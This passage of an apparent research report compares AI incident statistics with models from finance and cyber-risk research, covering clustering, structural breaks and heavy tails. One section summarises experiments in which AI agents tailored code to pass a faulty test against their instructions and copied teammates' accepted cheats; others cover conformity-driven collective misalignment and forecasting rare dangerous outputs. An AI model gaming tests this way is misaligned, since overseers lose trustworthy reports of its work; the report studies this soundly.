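Abraham and colleagues nevertheless describe the vehicle series as cycles of crisis and recovery. They say the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and the fatal Uber crash of 2018 each set off a "rapid expansion", and that incidents returned to normal within 6 to 12 months. But their rule for identifying a rapid expansion is easy to satisfy by chance. A month qualifies if it has at least one incident and the slope over a three-month window is above 0.05. Since counts are whole numbers, the slope is high enough whenever the window ends with at least one more incident than it started with.

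In a Poisson series with the same average, the last month of such a window has more incidents than the first month 29% of the time. Chance alone would therefore produce about 16 months of rapid expansion if the window is centred on the month being classified, or about 37 if it ends with that month, compared with the 16 observed.

Their other analyses also give little support to the cycles. They compared the six months before and after 17 events, such as fatal crashes, new regulations and company suspensions, and found no statistically significant change after correcting for multiple comparisons. Of the nine events they expected to raise the incident count, three were followed by a rise and four by a fall. Of the eight they expected to lower it, three were followed by a fall and four by a rise. Abraham and colleagues suggest that companies react so fast that the six months after a crash contain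 both the crisis and the recovery. Uber, for example, suspended testing within nine days. This is possible, but a series with no cycles would also produce mixed results like these.

Their forecasting model implies that one unexpected incident raises the forecast for later months by only about 0.05 incidents. In the GARCH example for daily returns, by contrast, a shock to the variance took 34 trading days to lose half its effect. One of their methods labels a single month an "extreme spike", but that month appears to have had four incidents. A Poisson series with a mean of 0.62 incidents a month has a 38% chance of at least one month with four or more incidents in 128 months.

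### Reports and duplicates that look like clusters

Elsewhere in the paper, Abraham and colleagues state that the variance was 12 to 14 times the mean in both domains, which seems to contradict the ratio of 1.21 for vehicles. The larger figure apparently comes from an earlier version of the analysis that counted news reports by date instead of counting incidents.

Counting reports can create this much overdispersion by itself. Suppose that incidents follow a Poisson process and that each one generates K news reports in the same month. For the monthly number of reports,

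variance / mean = E[K²] / E[K].

The 75 vehicle incidents have 565 reports, an average of 7.5 each. Even if the incidents were completely independent, the ratio would be 7.5 if each had exactly 7.5 reports, and between 12 and 14 if the standard deviation were six or seven reports per incident.

Errors in grouping reports into incidents have the same effect on a smaller scale. When Allmendinger and colleagues merged the three public databases, they instructed their language model to keep records apart when unsure, because leaving a duplicate does less harm than erasing an incident through a wrong merge. This is reasonable for a study of company disclosures, but it makes false clusters more likely. If 12% of independent incidents entered a database twice in the same month, the ratio of variance to mean would be about 1.21, the same as in the vehicle series.

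The vehicle data therefore contain little evidence of clustering but don't rule it out. They are also compatible with a true ratio of 1.5, which corresponds to a branching ratio of nearly 0.2. Abraham and colleagues tried fitting a Hawkes process but abandoned it because the data were too sparse. The AIID's vehicle counts also barely follow California's collision reports, so independent AIID entries would not imply independent crashes.

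The same paper contains the nearest thing to a dated record of severity. Abraham and colleagues weighted each vehicle incident 1, 3, 10 or 50 according to its national-security rating, then added up the weights by month. The monthly totals had a correlation of 0.47 with the monthly counts. But they looked for a trend rather than clustering, and only three incidents had a weight of 10 or more, too few and too far apart to reveal any clustering. These are listed under December 2017, May 2021 and January 2023, though the last, in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, happened in October 2023.

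### Deepfakes: a lasting rise

The deepfake series is much less even. It has 296 incidents in the 103 months from March 2017 to September 2025, or 2.9 a month. A Poisson process with that constant rate would leave about six months without incidents. But the average was only 0.2 to 0.3 a month until February 2022, and 6.5 a month after that. At the earlier rates, the first five years alone should contain about 48 months without incidents.

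Abraham and colleagues first adjusted these counts using a regression that allowed for public attention and the availability of deepfake tools. They measured attention by Google searches for "deepfake", and availability by the number of stars (user bookmarks) that eight software projects had on the code-sharing site GitHub, discounting older stars with a half-life of 24 months. An algorithm then divided the adjusted series into segments with different averages, with a penalty for each extra segment. It found a break in March 2022, after which the adjusted level stayed high for 43 months.

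Incidents have clearly become more frequent and stayed so, but it is unclear when the rise began. The raw count averaged 0.7 a month from October 2021 to December 2022, 6.7 from January 2023 to January 2025, and 13.2 over the next eight months. When Abraham and colleagues repeated the analysis with different half-lives, the main break fell in February 2022 or September 2021. They link the March 2022 break to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. However, in their list of tools they describe Roop as the trigger of a "viral explosion" in 2023, which would be too late to explain a break in March 2022.

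The adjustment also changes the level. Between February and September 2025 the raw count was at its highest, but the adjusted level was close to its average for the whole period because the tools had spread quickly. GitHub stars are a crude measure of use, so it is unclear whether risk per use had really fallen. Abraham and colleagues also warn that early deepfakes circulated in obscure forums and received less news coverage, which would exaggerate the rise.

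Deepfake incidents may also trigger each other. Even after the adjustments for attention and tools, a Poisson regression left a dispersion ratio of 1.85. Hardiman and Bouchaud's formula would convert that to a branching ratio of 0.26, but any change in the rate that the regression missed would also raise the dispersion ratio. The algorithm that found the break can't distinguish between these explanations, because it assumes that observations within a segment are independent. A self-exciting series can also have long busy periods, which the algorithm might treat as separate segments.

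The deepfake series also does not include severity. Abraham and colleagues point out that an academic demonstration video counts as much as an international fraud worth millions of dollars.

### How one break imitates slow decay

A single jump in the incident rate can produce the slow decay of autocorrelation that Cont lists among the facts about returns, even if no month's count affects another's. An example is a series of independent Poisson counts that average 0.5 a month for 60 months and then 6 a month for 43 months. These rates are invented but roughly resemble the deepfake series.

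Let p be the share of months in the first period and m₁ and m₂ the two averages. A month and its near neighbours usually belong to the same period, so both tend to be below the overall average or both above it. This gives them a covariance of about

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₂)² = 0.583 × 0.417 × 5.5² = 7.36.

The variance of the whole series is the same 7.36 plus the average Poisson variance of 2.80, or 10.15. The autocorrelation at short lags is therefore about 7.36/10.15 = 0.72. It declines gradually in a series of only 103 months, because at longer lags more pairs of months fall on opposite sides of the jump. The table compares the expected values with an exponential decay that starts at the same level.

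| Lag | Independent counts with one jump | Exponential decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 months | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| 12 months | 0.46 | 0.01 |

The autocorrelation in the middle column would be close to zero at every lag if an analyst computed it separately within each period. Without that separation, the analyst could easily mistake it for long memory, meaning dependence that fades so slowly that even distant events remain related. A power law through the values at lags 1 and 12 has an exponent of 0.17, and one through lags 1 and 24 has an exponent of 0.40, compared with Cont's range of 0.2 to 0.4 for absolute returns.

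The jump also makes the formula overestimate the branching ratio, n. The true value is zero, but the formula gives 0.48 with monthly counts, 0.76 with six-month windows and 0.82 with yearly windows. The error grows with window length here, although longer windows normally make this estimate more accurate.

### The same dispute in finance

Financial researchers have argued about this problem for decades. In *Is it really long memory we see in financial returns?*, Mikosch and Stărică simulated two GARCH series of 1,000 returns each, with different long-run variances. The autocorrelation of absolute returns vanished quickly within each series, but when they joined the two end to end, it decayed slowly and a power law with an exponent of 0.23 fitted it well. The term p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₂)² comes from their explanation, where m₁ and m₂ are average absolute returns rather than average counts.

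They found signs of the same effect in daily returns on the S&P index. When they extended a twenty-year sample by the four years from 1973, which included the oil crisis, the autocorrelation of absolute returns became almost constant at long lags. They also cite a study of weekly New York Stock Exchange returns from 1962 to 1987. A single GARCH model for the whole period had a persistence of 0.96 a week, so a shock to the variance would take 17 weeks to lose half its effect. In a model that allowed the variance to switch between levels, persistence fell to 0.4 and the half-life to less than a week.

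Diebold and Inoue (1999), in *Long Memory and Structural Change*, showed that structural breaks are most likely to be mistaken for long memory when they are rare. In one simulation, the average of a series switched between two levels about once in 1,000 periods. A standard test for long memory, which should give false positives 5% of the time, gave them in 63% of series with 1,000 observations and 90% of those with 2,500. The test also gave false positives in 17% of series that were almost pure noise when they had only 100 observations, about as many as there are months in the deepfake series.

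Diebold and Inoue argued that, in the cases they studied, rare breaks and long memory are two labels for the same phenomenon, and that long memory may still be a convenient description for forecasting. A later survey, *Fractional integration and cointegration* (2022), repeats this view. Mikosch and Stărică accept that the choice between the two is often a matter of belief, but conclude that analysts should re-estimate their models regularly instead of fitting one model to several decades of data.

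False long memory can also arise without breaks. *Volatility is rough* (2014) shows that standard procedures detect long memory in data from a model whose volatility does not have it in the usual sense. *The Long Memory of Order Flow in the Foreign Exchange Spot Market* (2015) notes that no single test can distinguish true long memory from every kind of change in the underlying process. Tests exist for particular alternatives, such as short memory with one break.

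A parallel dispute concerns self-exciting (Hawkes) models of price changes. Hardiman and Bouchaud found that the branching ratio for S&P futures approached 1 as they lengthened the window, which would mean that earlier price changes triggered nearly all later ones. Filimonov and Sornette (2013) had already objected to such estimates in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*. They fitted Hawkes processes to simulated Poisson data whose rate changed, and got branching ratios close to 1 when the true value was zero. Hardiman and Bouchaud acknowledge that their result holds only if a Hawkes process describes the market exactly.

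A temporary burst can mislead in the same way. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (2026) simulates a process whose branching ratio is normally 0.65 but briefly rises to 1.35. The ratio averages 0.79 over time, but fitting a model that assumes a constant ratio typically gives an estimate of 0.96. In 86% of the simulated records, a statistical test could not reject a value of 1.

Filimonov and Sornette recommend checking a fitted Hawkes model by measuring time in expected events instead of days. If the model is right, the gaps between events on this scale are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1. This check needs far more events than the vehicle series has.

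The difference between a break and self-excitation matters more for AI incidents than Diebold and Inoue's argument about labels might suggest. After a break caused by new software, the incident rate stays high until something else changes, whereas in a self-exciting process with n below 1 it falls back toward the background rate when the run of triggered incidents ends. Abraham and colleagues' deepfake forecasts vary widely with such assumptions. For the year after September 2025, three models predicted 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month.

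### A test for runs of severe incidents

These counts don't show whether one severe AI incident tends to follow another. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes AI incident analysis as nascent, and no published study appears to have tested for this pattern.

The test itself would be fairly simple. Put the incidents in order of date, and let x_i be the severity of incident i. Then calculate

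u_i = ln x_i − (expected ln x for that type of incident, period and exposure),

and measure the correlation between u_i and u_{i+k} for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Logarithms, or ranks, prevent one enormous incident from dominating the result. To see what chance would produce, shuffle the values of u many times among incidents of the same type and period. A correlation well above the shuffled ones would be evidence that severe incidents come in runs.

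Each adjustment removes a different false signal. As a chatbot gains users, each of its failures can become larger, so severities would rise together. A new type of harm could raise the average severity permanently, as the jump in the invented example raised the average count. After a disaster, journalists may cover minor failures they would normally ignore, which would hide a run of severe incidents, or look harder for other disasters, which would create a false one. Analysing only incidents severe enough that nearly all are recorded would reduce both distortions.

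An analyst who adjusts for enough breaks can explain away any slow pattern. It would be better to choose the break dates in advance from outside information, such as major software releases or new reporting laws, than to search for them in the severity data.

Weaker correlations take more incidents to detect. If severities are independent, the standard error of the estimated correlation is about 1/√N for N incidents. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation at the usual 5% level requires about 90 incidents if the correlation is 0.3, 200 if it is 0.2 and 800 if it is 0.1. The 75 vehicle incidents are therefore enough to detect only a strong correlation, above about 0.3, while the 1,498 rated incidents in MIT's tracker are enough to detect a much weaker one.

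A rank correlation uses only the order of severities, so MIT's five levels would be more useful here than for estimating a tail exponent. But most incidents share the lowest rating for any one type of harm, which leaves little variation to correlate. The dates would also need correcting, since errors of several months, like the one for the Cruise crash, would put many incidents in the wrong order.

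## Do the causes of large market moves have counterparts in AI systems?

Data on AI incidents are too sparse to settle whether severities follow a power law or cluster over time, so the case for borrowing a model from finance depends partly on whether AI systems fail for reasons like those behind large market moves. Similar causes would make similar statistics more plausible. But researchers still disagree about what causes the market patterns, and each explanation applies differently to AI.

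### Large funds, herds and chain reactions

*Institutional Investors and Stock Market Volatility* (Gabaix, Gopikrishnan and colleagues, 2006) attributes large price moves to trades by very large investors. In the paper's data on US mutual funds from 1961 to 1999, fund sizes follow a power law with a tail exponent of about 1, so funds above a given size are about ten times as common as funds above ten times that size. If funds traded in proportion to their size and prices moved in proportion to trades, returns would also have an exponent of about 1, a far heavier tail than they actually have.

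In the model, the cost of trading makes the tail lighter. A dealer who sells a large block of shares needs time to buy them back, and the price may rise in the meantime. That time is proportional to the volume V, and the typical price move grows with the square root of time, so the dealer charges a price concession proportional to √V. The fund's total cost is then proportional to V × √V = V^1.5. If funds refuse to risk more than a fixed percentage of their assets S on this cost,

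V ∝ S^(2/3) and return ∝ √V ∝ S^(1/3).

Raising a quantity to the power h divides its tail exponent by h. An exponent of 1 for fund sizes therefore becomes 1.5 for trading volumes and 3 for returns, close to the values that Gabaix and colleagues measured.

News also affects returns, but the product of two independent quantities has the lower of their two tail exponents. Unless news has an exponent below 3, an extreme move is more likely to come from a very large fund than from very important news. In the crash of 19 October 1987, for example, three portfolio insurers (firms whose programs sold shares as prices fell) accounted for almost $2 billion of the $21 billion traded.

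The theory has had mixed support. Farmer and Lillo, in *On the origin of power law tails in price fluctuations*, objected that price impact grows much more slowly than the square root of volume, and that transaction volumes in London's electronic market have no power-law tail. Gabaix's group replied in *On the Origin of Power-Law Fluctuations in Stock Prices* with new estimates that supported the square-root relationship for large volumes. *What drives mutual fund asset concentration?* (2008) reports that fund sizes fit a lognormal distribution well, but not a power law.

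The best data come from *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024), which used the orders of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. The square-root law held up very well, with an average exponent of 0.489 and little more variation between stocks than chance would produce. But the theory also predicts that price impact should rise less steeply with order size in stocks whose order sizes have heavier tails, and Sato and Kanazawa found no such correlation. Their test assumes that fund sizes have a tail exponent of exactly 1, so large investors may still cause many large moves, but the theory's derivation of a tail exponent of 3 for returns looks doubtful.

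*Herd behavior and aggregate fluctuations in financial markets*, by Cont and Bouchaud, showed that traders of equal size can also produce a heavy tail. Their model links any two of N traders with probability c/N, so each trader has about c links on average. Traders who are linked, directly or through others, form a group that buys or sells together, and each group decides independently. When c is slightly below 1, group sizes follow a power law with exponent 1.5, up to a size beyond which groups become exponentially rare. With c = 0.9 and 1,000 orders in a period, the kurtosis of returns is about 10 above the Gaussian value. If c reaches 1, a single group can contain a sizeable share of the market, and its decision to sell causes a crash. Cont and Bouchaud acknowledge that nothing in the model keeps c close to 1.

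In a model by the economist André Orléan, every trader imitates every other equally. Weak imitation gives a Gaussian distribution, and strong imitation gives one with two peaks, because nearly everyone buys or nearly everyone sells. Neither has a heavy tail, so herding needs groups of very different sizes to produce one.

Self-exciting models, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, mainly explain clustering. *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2012) fits one to price changes in S&P 500 futures, using windows of 10 to 30 minutes. It estimates that earlier price changes triggered about 30% of price changes in 1998 and more than 70% from 2007 onward, and attributes the increase to automated trading.

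Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, allowed the triggering effect to last much longer and estimated a branching ratio near 1 throughout 1998–2011. They also simulated markets in which the ratio stayed at 1 while trading got faster. When applied to these markets, the short-window method gave estimates below 1 that rose over the years, much as in the earlier study, because more of the triggered trading fell inside each window. On this account, reactions had become faster but no more common. But a changing background rate can also push the estimate toward 1, as the previous section explained.

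More data may not settle how close the branching ratio n is to 1. Herrera-Marín (2026), in *Learning the exogenous rate but not the distance to criticality*, shows that N events carry roughly N(1 − n)² of information about the gap 1 − n. For a million events and an estimated ratio of 0.999, that is 1, which is too little to distinguish 0.999 from 0.998. Yet the average event leads to a family of 1,000 events if the ratio is 0.999 and 500 if it is 0.998.

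Self-excitation can also produce very unequal sizes if an analyst counts each family of events as one. The variance of family size is n/(1 − n)³. With n = 0.5, the average family has two events and the standard deviation is also 2. With n = 0.9, the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 30.

### One fault, many users

Unequal size has the clearest counterpart in AI, because a fault in a widely used system can reach all its users:

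people harmed = users × share affected.

If the two factors are independent, harm has a tail at least as heavy as that of user numbers. If user numbers have a tail exponent of 1, as fund sizes may, the exponent for harm would be 1 or less, compared with 3 for returns. A large fund can trade cautiously to limit its costs, but a fault in a chatbot doesn't become less severe as the chatbot gains users.

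Developers may test popular systems more thoroughly and repair them faster. But this would raise the exponent from 1 to 3 only if harm grew as the cube root of the number of users. A fault in a system with a thousand times as many users would then harm only ten times as many people, which seems a lot to expect from better testing.

World population sets an upper limit on the tail. If system sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 1, from 1,000 to 8 billion users, the average system has about 15,900 users. Each tenfold range contributes the same amount to this average, so the few systems with 100 million to a billion users would contribute as much as all those with 1,000 to 10,000. These sizes are invented, and the dispute over mutual funds shows that a power law is hard to establish even when sizes are on record.

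Differences in how many users AI systems have make the tail of incident severity heavy only when the same fault affects many users. If a chatbot gives bad advice in separate conversations for unrelated reasons, having more users leads to more incidents, each with one victim.

### Products built on one base model

Many companies build products by adapting the same general-purpose model, called a base model, so a flaw in that model can make many products fail together. If 100 products each have a 1% chance of failing in a given month, and they fail independently, ten or more will fail in the same month about once in a million years.

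Now suppose that half of each product's risk comes from a shared flaw that breaks all 100 at once. The average is still about one failure a month, but all 100 fail together about once in 17 years. The correlation between any two products' failures is 0.5. Even if it were 0.05, all 100 would fail together about once in 170 years. This is why insurers worry about correlated losses.

A shared flaw makes disasters much more likely, but it doesn't produce a power law. In the example, the number of failures is usually close to zero and occasionally 100, with almost nothing in between. This resembles Orléan's two-peaked distribution more than Cont and Bouchaud's heavy tail. Cont and Bouchaud use random links and deliberately exclude a centre connected to everyone, but a base model is such a centre.

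A smoother heavy tail could arise if products share many components, some used much more widely than others. For example, a code library might be used in two products, a data set in 20 and a base model in thousands. This pattern is plausible for software, but there is no reason to expect the exponent of 1.5 that comes from random links.

Correlation between ordinary errors is also a poor measure of this danger. Suppose two models' error scores are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.5. When one model makes an error from its worst 1%, the other does so only about 13% of the time, and this share falls toward zero for rarer errors. In the shared-flaw example, when one product fails, each of the others fails about half the time. Average agreement on a benchmark could be the same in both cases, so researchers would need to measure how often models make the same serious errors.

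### Cheating that spreads between agents

There is experimental evidence that AI agents can also copy each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade them to tailor code to the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

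Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. To find the cause, Vaid gave other agents planted records that differed in a single feature. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat still cheated.

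Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first of two problems, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds when honest agents stayed silent. It reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

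Copying can't explain all of the cheating. At most six of the 191 non-planted agents in each network could see the planted cheat at the start, but about 21 agents (11%) cheated in the first round after it. Vaid noticed that some agents cheated before any neighbour had, and tested possible reasons. Seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from zero to 14%. In a separate experiment, agents working alone cheated in 44% of cases when told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 6% for team agents who had an empty record and no such message.

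A common cause and copying therefore both produced clusters, even in an experiment where the researcher controlled nearly everything. The two causes would be much harder to separate in incident records, where analysts see only dates and descriptions. The branching ratio would also depend on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second network problem, despite the planted cheater.

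Weaknesses also varied greatly between models. With no cheat in the record, 44% of agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated, as did 17% of those running gpt-5.6-terra and 9% of those running gpt-4.1. A single accepted cheat raised these shares to 96%, 58% and 86%. Two open models were also susceptible, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. These average rates don't show whether different models fail on the same problems, but they suggest that a company running all its agents on one model could see nearly all of them cheat, or none, depending on the model.

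Another experiment found a similar all-or-nothing pattern in agents' opinions. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, asked groups of agents to choose between two opinions after seeing everyone else's choice. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. If m is the share holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, the probability that an agent picks the first is approximately

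P(m) = ½ · {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]},

where β measures conformity and h the model's own preference. With no preference (h = 0), a large group has two stable outcomes once β exceeds 1. At β = 1.5, for instance, it settles with about 93% of agents on one side or the other.

On some topics, a temporary push permanently changed a group's opinion. When De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents with a fixed opinion on gender to a group of 50, the group switched sides and did not switch back after the 35 were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. In an incident series, such a switch would look like a lasting jump rather than a self-exciting burst.

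Vaid's tasks were artificial coding problems, and De Marzo and colleagues studied stated opinions, so neither study measured harm. The studies make clustering plausible where agents read each other's work, but they don't estimate a tail exponent for severity or how often such chains occur in deployed systems.

### When does crossing a threshold give a power law?

A heavy tail might also arise in a single system that suddenly becomes dangerous. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Elija Perrier imagines a system controlled by a fluctuating quantity θ, such as its computing resources or the strength of an attack on it. Below a critical value θ_c the system stays safe. Above it, the system jumps to a different state and does harm Y. The central theorem assumes that, for large y,

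P(Y > y) = P(θ ≥ θ_c + η(y)), where η(y) shrinks to zero as y grows.

This can't be right if harm is always finite. As y grows, the left side must fall to zero, but the right side approaches the probability of crossing the threshold at all, which is positive.

The theorem's condition depends on how harm varies with the distance d = θ − θ_c. If harm is infinite at the threshold and falls with distance, it exceeds y only when θ lies in a narrow band just above θ_c. The probability that θ lies in this band is roughly proportional to the band's width, which gives a power law for almost any smooth distribution of θ. If harm grows with distance, η(y) grows with y, and the tail of harm depends on the tail of θ. The table shows the results for several cases.

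| Harm in proportion to | Tail of harm if θ is Gaussian | Tail of harm if θ has a power-law tail with exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√d | power law, exponent 2 | power law, exponent 2 |
| √d | lighter than Gaussian | power law, exponent 6 |
| d | Gaussian | power law, exponent 3 |
| d³ | heavy, but not a power law | power law, exponent 1 |

Only the first row produces a power law from a Gaussian θ, and it requires a system that barely crosses the threshold to do more harm than one that goes far beyond it. That is hard to believe if θ is computing power or the strength of an attack. If harm is proportional to the size of the new state, Perrier's main worked example (a "fold" in catastrophe theory) belongs in the second row, where crossing the threshold makes the tail of harm lighter than that of θ. The new state is also close to zero just above the threshold, so the example lacks the sudden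 jump that motivates the argument.

Thresholds may well exist in AI systems, and crossing one could be disastrous. But the argument produces a power law only if θ already follows a power law or if harm is greatest right at the threshold. Perrier tests neither condition on data.

### Rare failures at large scale

Even without thresholds, a system can look safe in testing and fail after release because it then handles far more queries. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, ten million queries will almost certainly produce at least one, but a test with 1,000 queries would probably find none.

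Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict such failures from small tests. For each query they estimate the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then convert it to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, with the logarithm of the share of queries above each score on the other axis. Extending the line gives the highest probability to expect among a larger number of queries.

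Suppose, using invented numbers, that the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in queries halves the exponent, so the worst of 10,000 queries should have a probability of 10⁻² and the worst of 100,000 a probability of 10⁻¹. Even if every query in a small test almost never works, a larger set can include one that works one time in ten.

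They tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models, mostly with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the actual probability. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. A lognormal fitted to all the queries did worse, with an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

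The forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of queries after release as the testers did. Attackers who adapt to the model would violate this assumption. The experiments also covered increases in the number of queries of at most about a thousandfold, whereas deployed models can receive billions of queries a day.

The method uses extreme-value theory, but it doesn't imply that harm has a heavy tail. A straight line on its axes means that the score ψ has an exponential tail, and p can never exceed 1. The method predicts how often a model will produce dangerous instructions, but the harm depends on whether anyone follows them and how many people are exposed. An answer that hurts nobody might be as likely as one that hurts hundreds.

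Wider use could still explain some changes in incident counts. When a system is released to many more users, rare failures that were always possible start to appear, and the incident rate jumps and stays high. If only the dates of incidents were recorded, this would look like the lasting break in the deepfake series, even though no incident triggered another.

### Borrowed money and forced sales

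The feedback that turns market losses into further losses has no general counterpart in AI. Suppose a fund has bought $100 million of shares with $80 million of borrowed money, and cannot hold more than five times its own capital in shares. If prices fall by 5%, the shares are worth $95 million and the fund's capital drops from $20 million to $15 million. It can now hold only $75 million of shares, so it has to sell $20 million, about a fifth of its shares. Those sales push prices down further and may force other indebted funds to sell too.

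Gabaix and colleagues treat the collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management as an example of how one large institution can disrupt a market. The collapse set off a spike in volatility that took several months to subside. Their model explains the size of the first shock, but they leave the cascade that follows it to future work. Even an exact AI counterpart to unequal fund sizes would therefore not explain the cascade.

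A chatbot's failure doesn't reduce the capital of other chatbots or make them behave badly. Operators usually respond to a serious incident by repairing the system or switching it off, as Cruise did with its robotaxis, and this reduces exposure to further harm. AI systems that trade or lend are an exception, because their mistakes can spread through prices and debts just as other traders' and lenders' mistakes do. For other AI systems, one severe incident is likely to cause another only through a more specific route, such as agents copying each other or attackers reusing a successful method.

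## Are cyber, operational and accident losses a better guide than returns?

Records of data breaches, bank losses and reactor accidents resemble AI incident databases much more than price series do. Each entry is a separate event that can cause a loss but not a gain, and it is recorded only if someone notices and reports it. The delays are also similar. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) reports a mean of 182 days and a median of 33 between an incident and its first notice in Advisen, a commercial database of cyber incidents. For vehicle incidents in the AIID, the mean was 170 days and the median about 17. Only 5% of Advisen's 111,253 incidents have a known financial loss.

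These records still contain far more measured losses than any list of AI incidents, so researchers have been able to fit tails to them.

### Data breaches: power law or lognormal?

*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) analysed 956 events between 2000 and 2008, mostly in the United States, in which organisations lost personal data. Above about 70,000 identities, the number lost per event followed a power law with α = 0.7 ± 0.1, which implies an infinite mean. The rate of events grew explosively until July 2006 and then levelled off, but the distribution of sizes barely changed. It also did not differ detectably between businesses, universities, government agencies and medical institutions.

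The database contained fewer thefts of under 70,000 identities than the power law predicts, which Maillart and Sornette attributed to missing reports. They roughly estimated that attackers had constant access to the home computers of 50 million Americans, yet the database contained almost no thefts from individuals.

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, instead treated the shortage of small events as part of the distribution. They fitted more than 20 distributions to 2,253 US breaches from 2005 to 2015 with a known number of records. Only the lognormal passed their test of fit, although breaches above a million records deviated from it.

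The two results conflict less than they seem to. For malicious breaches, the lognormal fitted by Edwards and colleagues has a median of 3,141 records and a standard deviation of 3.28 in the natural logarithm of size. On a log-log plot, a straight line joining the points on its survival function at 70,000 records and at 100 million records has a slope of −0.74, almost the same as Maillart and Sornette's exponent. Edwards and colleagues call the two tails indistinguishable. Maillart and Sornette compared the power law with a stretched exponential but not with a lognormal.

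The models differ more in their predictions for larger breaches. The lognormal has a finite mean of about 680,000 records, 216 times its median. The largest breach in the data of Edwards and colleagues exposed 130 million records, but a 2013 breach at Yahoo, which the company disclosed later, affected nearly 3 billion accounts. Under the lognormal's central estimates, a malicious breach of that size should happen about once in 1,000 years. A power law with α = 0.7 and the same number of breaches above 70,000 records gives once in 140 years. The Yahoo breach therefore favours the power law by a factor of about seven, which is moderate evidence from one event.

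The Yahoo breach also exceeded the maximum size estimated by Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*. They studied 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records between 2007 and April 2015, which made up 7% of the events in their database but 99% of the records lost. The exponent fell from 0.57 to 0.37 over the period, and a likelihood test strongly supported a maximum breach size (p ≈ 10⁻⁷). They estimated the maximum at about 200 million records, growing by half over the next five years, but Yahoo's breach was more than ten times as large.

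Wheatley and colleagues' finding that the exponent fell is also uncertain. They had to leave out almost 40% of events that had no recorded size, and Edwards and colleagues found no trend in the size of US breaches over nearly the same years.

### From stolen records to dollars

Studies of cost usually start from databases of operational losses, which come from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events such as fraud. In *Modelling and Management of Cyber Risk*, Eling and Wirfs (2015) identified 994 cyber incidents among 22,075 operational losses between 1971 and 2009. In *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (2019), they used a high threshold to separate "cyber risks of daily life" from extreme ones, much as McNeil and Frey did for returns.

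Eling, Ibragimov and Ning extended this work to losses since 2001. They used Advisen and SAS OpRisk, a database of publicly reported operational losses above $100,000. Their preferred estimates were:

| Losses in dollars | Tail exponent α | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advisen: malicious cyber incidents | 0.90 | 0.63–1.17 |
| Advisen: negligent cyber incidents | 0.64 | 0.33–0.94 |
| SAS: malicious cyber incidents | 0.97 | 0.64–1.29 |
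| SAS: negligent cyber incidents | 1.15 | 0.66–1.64 |
| SAS: other malicious operational losses | 1.05 | 0.79–1.30 |
| SAS: other negligent operational losses | 1.11 | 0.95–1.28 |

Eling and colleagues conclude that cyber risk has an infinite mean in most cases. The evidence is weaker for dollar losses, because only one of the six intervals for the tail exponent lies wholly below 1, the range that implies an infinite mean. The result also depends on the threshold. For other negligent losses, the exponent is 1.11 when estimated from the largest 353 losses, which implies a finite mean, but 0.98 when estimated from the largest 1,179, which implies an infinite one.

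Their preferred exponents for the number of records or accounts are lower, between 0.43 and 0.82. The difference in units may explain much of the gap. Edwards and colleagues cite a formula in which the cost of a breach grows as the number of records to the power 0.76. Under that formula, an exponent of 0.7 for records becomes 0.7/0.76 = 0.92 for dollars, close to the estimates for malicious incidents.

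Cyber losses and other operational losses have similar tail exponents in the SAS data. *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) nevertheless found cyber risks distinctive, partly because the losses are so interrelated. So even if single losses have similar tails, the chance that many firms suffer losses together may differ.

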